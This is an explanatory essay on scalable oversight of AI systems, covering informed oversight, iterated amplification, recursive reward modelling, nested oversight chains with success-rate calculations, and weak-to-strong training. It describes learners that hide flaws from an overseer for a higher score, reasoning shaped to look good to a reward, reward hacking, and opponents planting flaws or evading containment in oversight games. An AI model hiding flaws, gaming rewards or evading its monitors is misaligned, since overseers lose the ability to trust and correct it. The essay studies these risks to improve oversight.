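The overseer can easily check the learner's work if the learner reveals its full sudoku solution or the input to its function, but getting it to reveal such information is harder. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's idea of adding a reward for informative explanations to the overseer's score. This reward conflicts with the score when an honest explanation would lower the score.

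Suppose a flawed answer scores 8 if the learner leaves the flaw unexplained and 3 if it explains the flaw, while a sound answer scores 6. With a bonus of 1 for a good explanation, the learner does best by giving the flawed answer without explaining the flaw, which scores 8, compared with 4 for explaining the flaw and 7 for a sound answer with an explanation. With a bonus of 3, the sound answer with an explanation scores highest, at 9. The bonus has to exceed 2 here, but to set it correctly, the designer would have to know how much the overseer overrates answers with hidden flaws.

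Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and an overseer can read it. But if that reasoning affects the reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Developers therefore have a reason to use the reasoning only for monitoring, but it is easy to expose it to the reward by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

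### Two objections to relying on a smarter overseer

Training can exploit flaws in an overseer's scoring that the learner never looked for and couldn't describe, so it might defeat even an overseer that could outwit the learner. Checking the learner's reasoning for deliberate deception would then reveal nothing. Wang's experiments fit this objection, because learners fooled much larger judges mostly with fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes.

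The other objection is that performance suffers if an overseer protects itself by rejecting everything it doesn't understand, because some good decisions are hard to explain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a famous match. No human would have recommended the move, yet it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An overseer that rewarded only moves it could justify would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

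In Go, the overseer can wait and see who wins. In other tasks, a learner rewarded for results may find actions that only make the results look good. A cautious overseer therefore limits the learner to roughly the actions the overseer can understand, which is acceptable only if the overseer keeps improving.

### Building the overseer from copies of the learner

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way for the overseer to keep improving. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current learner, and combines the replies into an answer. The learner then trains to produce that answer directly.

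At first, the learner's replies are useless, and it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it has learned the simple answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the learner trains on those answers. The overseer is the person working with several copies of the learner, so it improves as the learner does. It stays "modestly smarter" than a single copy, so the learner always has something to learn.

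In one test task, for example, a shuffling rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item will be after many shuffles. To find an item's position after 32 shuffles, the overseer asks a copy of the learner where the item will be after 16, then asks where an item starting from there will be after 16 more. The learner has to give the 32-shuffle answer in a single step.

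Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five tasks of this kind, with a simple program in place of the person. Compared with training on correct answers, amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but the learner still mastered the tasks. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split up the questions, because a second network learned to imitate that program, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

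The overseer in these tests used copies of the learner, so it had no advantage in parameters. It was stronger because it called the learner and the question-splitting network 3 to 10 times for each answer. DeepSeek's proof verifier similarly stayed useful by running many checks on each proof.

Mistakes could build up in such a system. Suppose the learner is right 99% of the time on the easiest questions, and each harder question needs two correct answers from the level below. If errors are independent, accuracy falls to 98% at the second level, 96% at the third, 92% at the fourth and 85% at the fifth, even if the learner copies its overseer perfectly. In the shuffling task, which had about this many levels, the overseer was only slightly less accurate at each level than the learner at the level below. The learner kept practising questions of all sizes, so errors on the easy ones could shrink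 while it worked on the hard ones.

The experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems in this way. Christiano and colleagues argue that the method doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the learner has a better answer to imitate. In their example of comparing two public transport plans, separate copies could estimate costs, look for risks and ask which groups each plan would serve badly. A judgement that rests on long experience, like a Go player's feel for a position, may be harder to divide.

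Imitation also limits the opportunities for reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead train the learner to maximise a reward function learned from the amplified overseer. The learner could then search for the overseer's errors. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano grants that informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification works quite well, most likely when the overseer has to recognise catastrophic behaviour.

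A stronger overseer of this kind also costs more for every answer it checks. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that a developer with many actions to oversee must set a budget for each one, which determines how subtle a problem the overseer can catch. If checking an answer costs ten times as much as writing it, checking every answer multiplies the total cost by 11, while checking one in ten only doubles it. So the overseer's lead depends partly on how much the developer will pay.

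### Earlier models as assistants

Leike and colleagues propose a similar scheme, recursive reward modelling, in which the user judges each new agent's work with help from agents already trained. The user trains the first agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent helps the user judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

For example, a user would need far too long to read and grade every draft when training a model to write novels. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user could grade the novel using these reports. Each assistant's job is much easier than writing the novel, so each can be weaker overall than the model being trained, as long as the user and the assistants together can judge the result.

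A chain of overseers depends on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They note that this fails for a bare yes-or-no question, because judging the answer requires working it out. The assumption may hold if the learner must also explain its answer.

The assistants must also cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, training may make the ending worse to improve whatever the assistants do check. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions, which is close to debate.

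It is an open question whether errors accumulate along the chain. A small mistake by one assistant might cause a larger one in the agent it helps to train, or later checks might correct it. If the errors stay within bounds, the argument works like a proof by induction, in which a trustworthy first agent helps to train a trustworthy second, and so on up the chain. But an assistant that was reliable on 200-page novels may not be reliable on whatever the next agent writes, so each link needs separate evidence that the assistant is reliable.

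### How many steps to take

Engels and colleagues tried to calculate when a chain would work. In this process, which they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does.

The researchers first measured single steps by having language models play four games. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as the opponent trying to defeat oversight. They then compared both ratings with the models' general ability, measured by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The last column below gives the estimated chance of success when the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps.

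| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | Overseers improved, opponents didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Both improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Both improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played scenario | Overseers improved, opponents barely changed | 9.4% |

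Debate has by far the highest success rate of the four games, but that rate is little better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random in a single debate would be right 50% of the time. A player acting at random would almost never win the other games. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

In the coding game, more capable opponents won more often because they more often planted a flaw that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss these flaws than working flaws from less capable models. The gap in general capability between the two models therefore seems a poor guide to how well the overseer detects flaws in this game.

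To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues divide the total gap into equal parts. In the simplest case, a model's rating in the game rises by one point for every point of general ability, both as overseer and as opponent. Their formula is then equivalent to

$$P(n)=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(G/n-a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

Here P is the chance that the whole chain succeeds, n is the number of steps, and G is the total gap in general ability. a is the overseer's built-in advantage, measured as the number of rating points by which it would lead an opponent of equal general ability in this game. This advantage might come from a task that is easier to check than to do, or from information that only the overseer has.

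The table works through a total gap of 400 points.

| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 | Advantage of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

If overseers have a 400-point advantage, spanning the gap in one step succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting it into two steps gives each overseer a net lead of 200 points and a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each overseer succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

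If the overseer has no built-in advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. However small the step, the overseer is still slightly weaker than its opponent and wins less than half the time, so a chain of such contests soon fails. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case, although its chance of success may be very low.

They also prove that, as the overseer's advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, which is one step for every 174 points of general ability, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500. In an ordinary contest with no built-in advantage, a player 174 points behind would win about 27% of the time. The best chain therefore still leaves a noticeable gap at each step, because every extra step adds a risk. If the first overseer already plays the game as well as possible, smarter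 intermediate overseers add nothing, and one step is best.

The best number of steps changes when overseers and opponents gain from general ability at different rates. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where overseers gained more than opponents did, the calculated best number of steps rises as the total gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one is best for large gaps. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

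These figures are rough. The models tested covered only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for a gap of 400 extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The debate tests used only 20 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers prompted the opponents to work against the overseer but didn't train them to do it. They also never ran a complete chain, so they assumed that the steps succeed or fail independently.

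That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If a model that evades its overseer helps the next model do the same, one failure makes others more likely, though the formula already treats the chain as having failed after one. If all the overseers find the same cases easy or hard, they will tend to succeed on the same cases. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time would then both succeed in up to 76% of cases instead of 58%.

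A developer may also need to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If each chain has a 94% chance of success, the chance that 12 independent chains all succeed is about 48%.

### Intermediate models as teachers

Chains can also pass on labels. In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor can label data for a slightly stronger student, which then labels data for an even stronger one. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping and found that it helped with chess puzzles, where students learned much more when their supervisors were only slightly weaker.

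Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, and three increasingly capable students could reach 68%, 76% and 84% with correct labels. If the strongest student learns directly from the supervisor and recovers 20% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own 84% ceiling, it reaches 65%. If the supervisor instead trains the weakest student, each student trains the next, and each recovers 50% of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling, their accuracies are 64%, 70% and 77%. Even if each student recovered only 20%, the chain would beat direct training, with a final accuracy of 68%.

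Unlike in the Elo calculation, one mistake doesn't end the chain here, because a later student can correct it. But the example assumes that every student recovers the same share. In practice, the mistakes that survive the first step are the ones the first student learned easily, and the next student may learn them easily too. The second and third steps could therefore recover less than the first.

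Intermediate models can also help when the teacher is stronger than the student. In 2019, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a "teacher assistant", a medium-sized model that learns from a large teacher and then teaches a small student. The assistant is meant to reduce the capacity gap, in which a better teacher produces a worse student.

What an assistant learns from matters as well as its size, because an assistant that only copies its teacher won't always help the student. In the example from Busbridge and colleagues, a teacher that used four patterns gave each a weight of 0.5, which was too low for a student that could learn only two. An assistant with room for three patterns would copy those weights, leaving the student no better off. If the assistant learned from real data instead, it could give its patterns larger weights, and the student would benefit.

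The two kinds of chain solve different problems. A teacher assistant makes a good target easier for a weaker model to copy, and researchers can check the result against the original teacher or the real data. Bootstrapping has to pass a goal to a model stronger than any trusted teacher, where such a check may not exist. Engels and colleagues suggest that researchers could apply their calculation to training on weak labels too, but they haven't done so.

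### Which model grades the next one

These schemes are still mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also finds no literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

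In published experiments, companies have used graders above, at, and below the learner's level. *Nemotron-Cascade* used reward models up to ten times the learner's size, DeepSeek used a verifier and prover of the same size, and the debate experiments with Gemini used a judge weaker than the learner. DeepSeek's repeated training cycles come closest to a chain, but the verifier and prover improved together, so the experiment didn't test whether a series of models could extend oversight across a large gap in ability.

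AI systems have also begun to work on the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes copies of Claude that proposed methods of weak-to-strong supervision, ran experiments and shared their findings. A remote server sent back the performance gap recovered by each idea, so the copies didn't have to judge for themselves how well it had worked. Researchers can compute this score only where they can measure the ceiling, which they can't do for a model that nobody knows how to supervise well.
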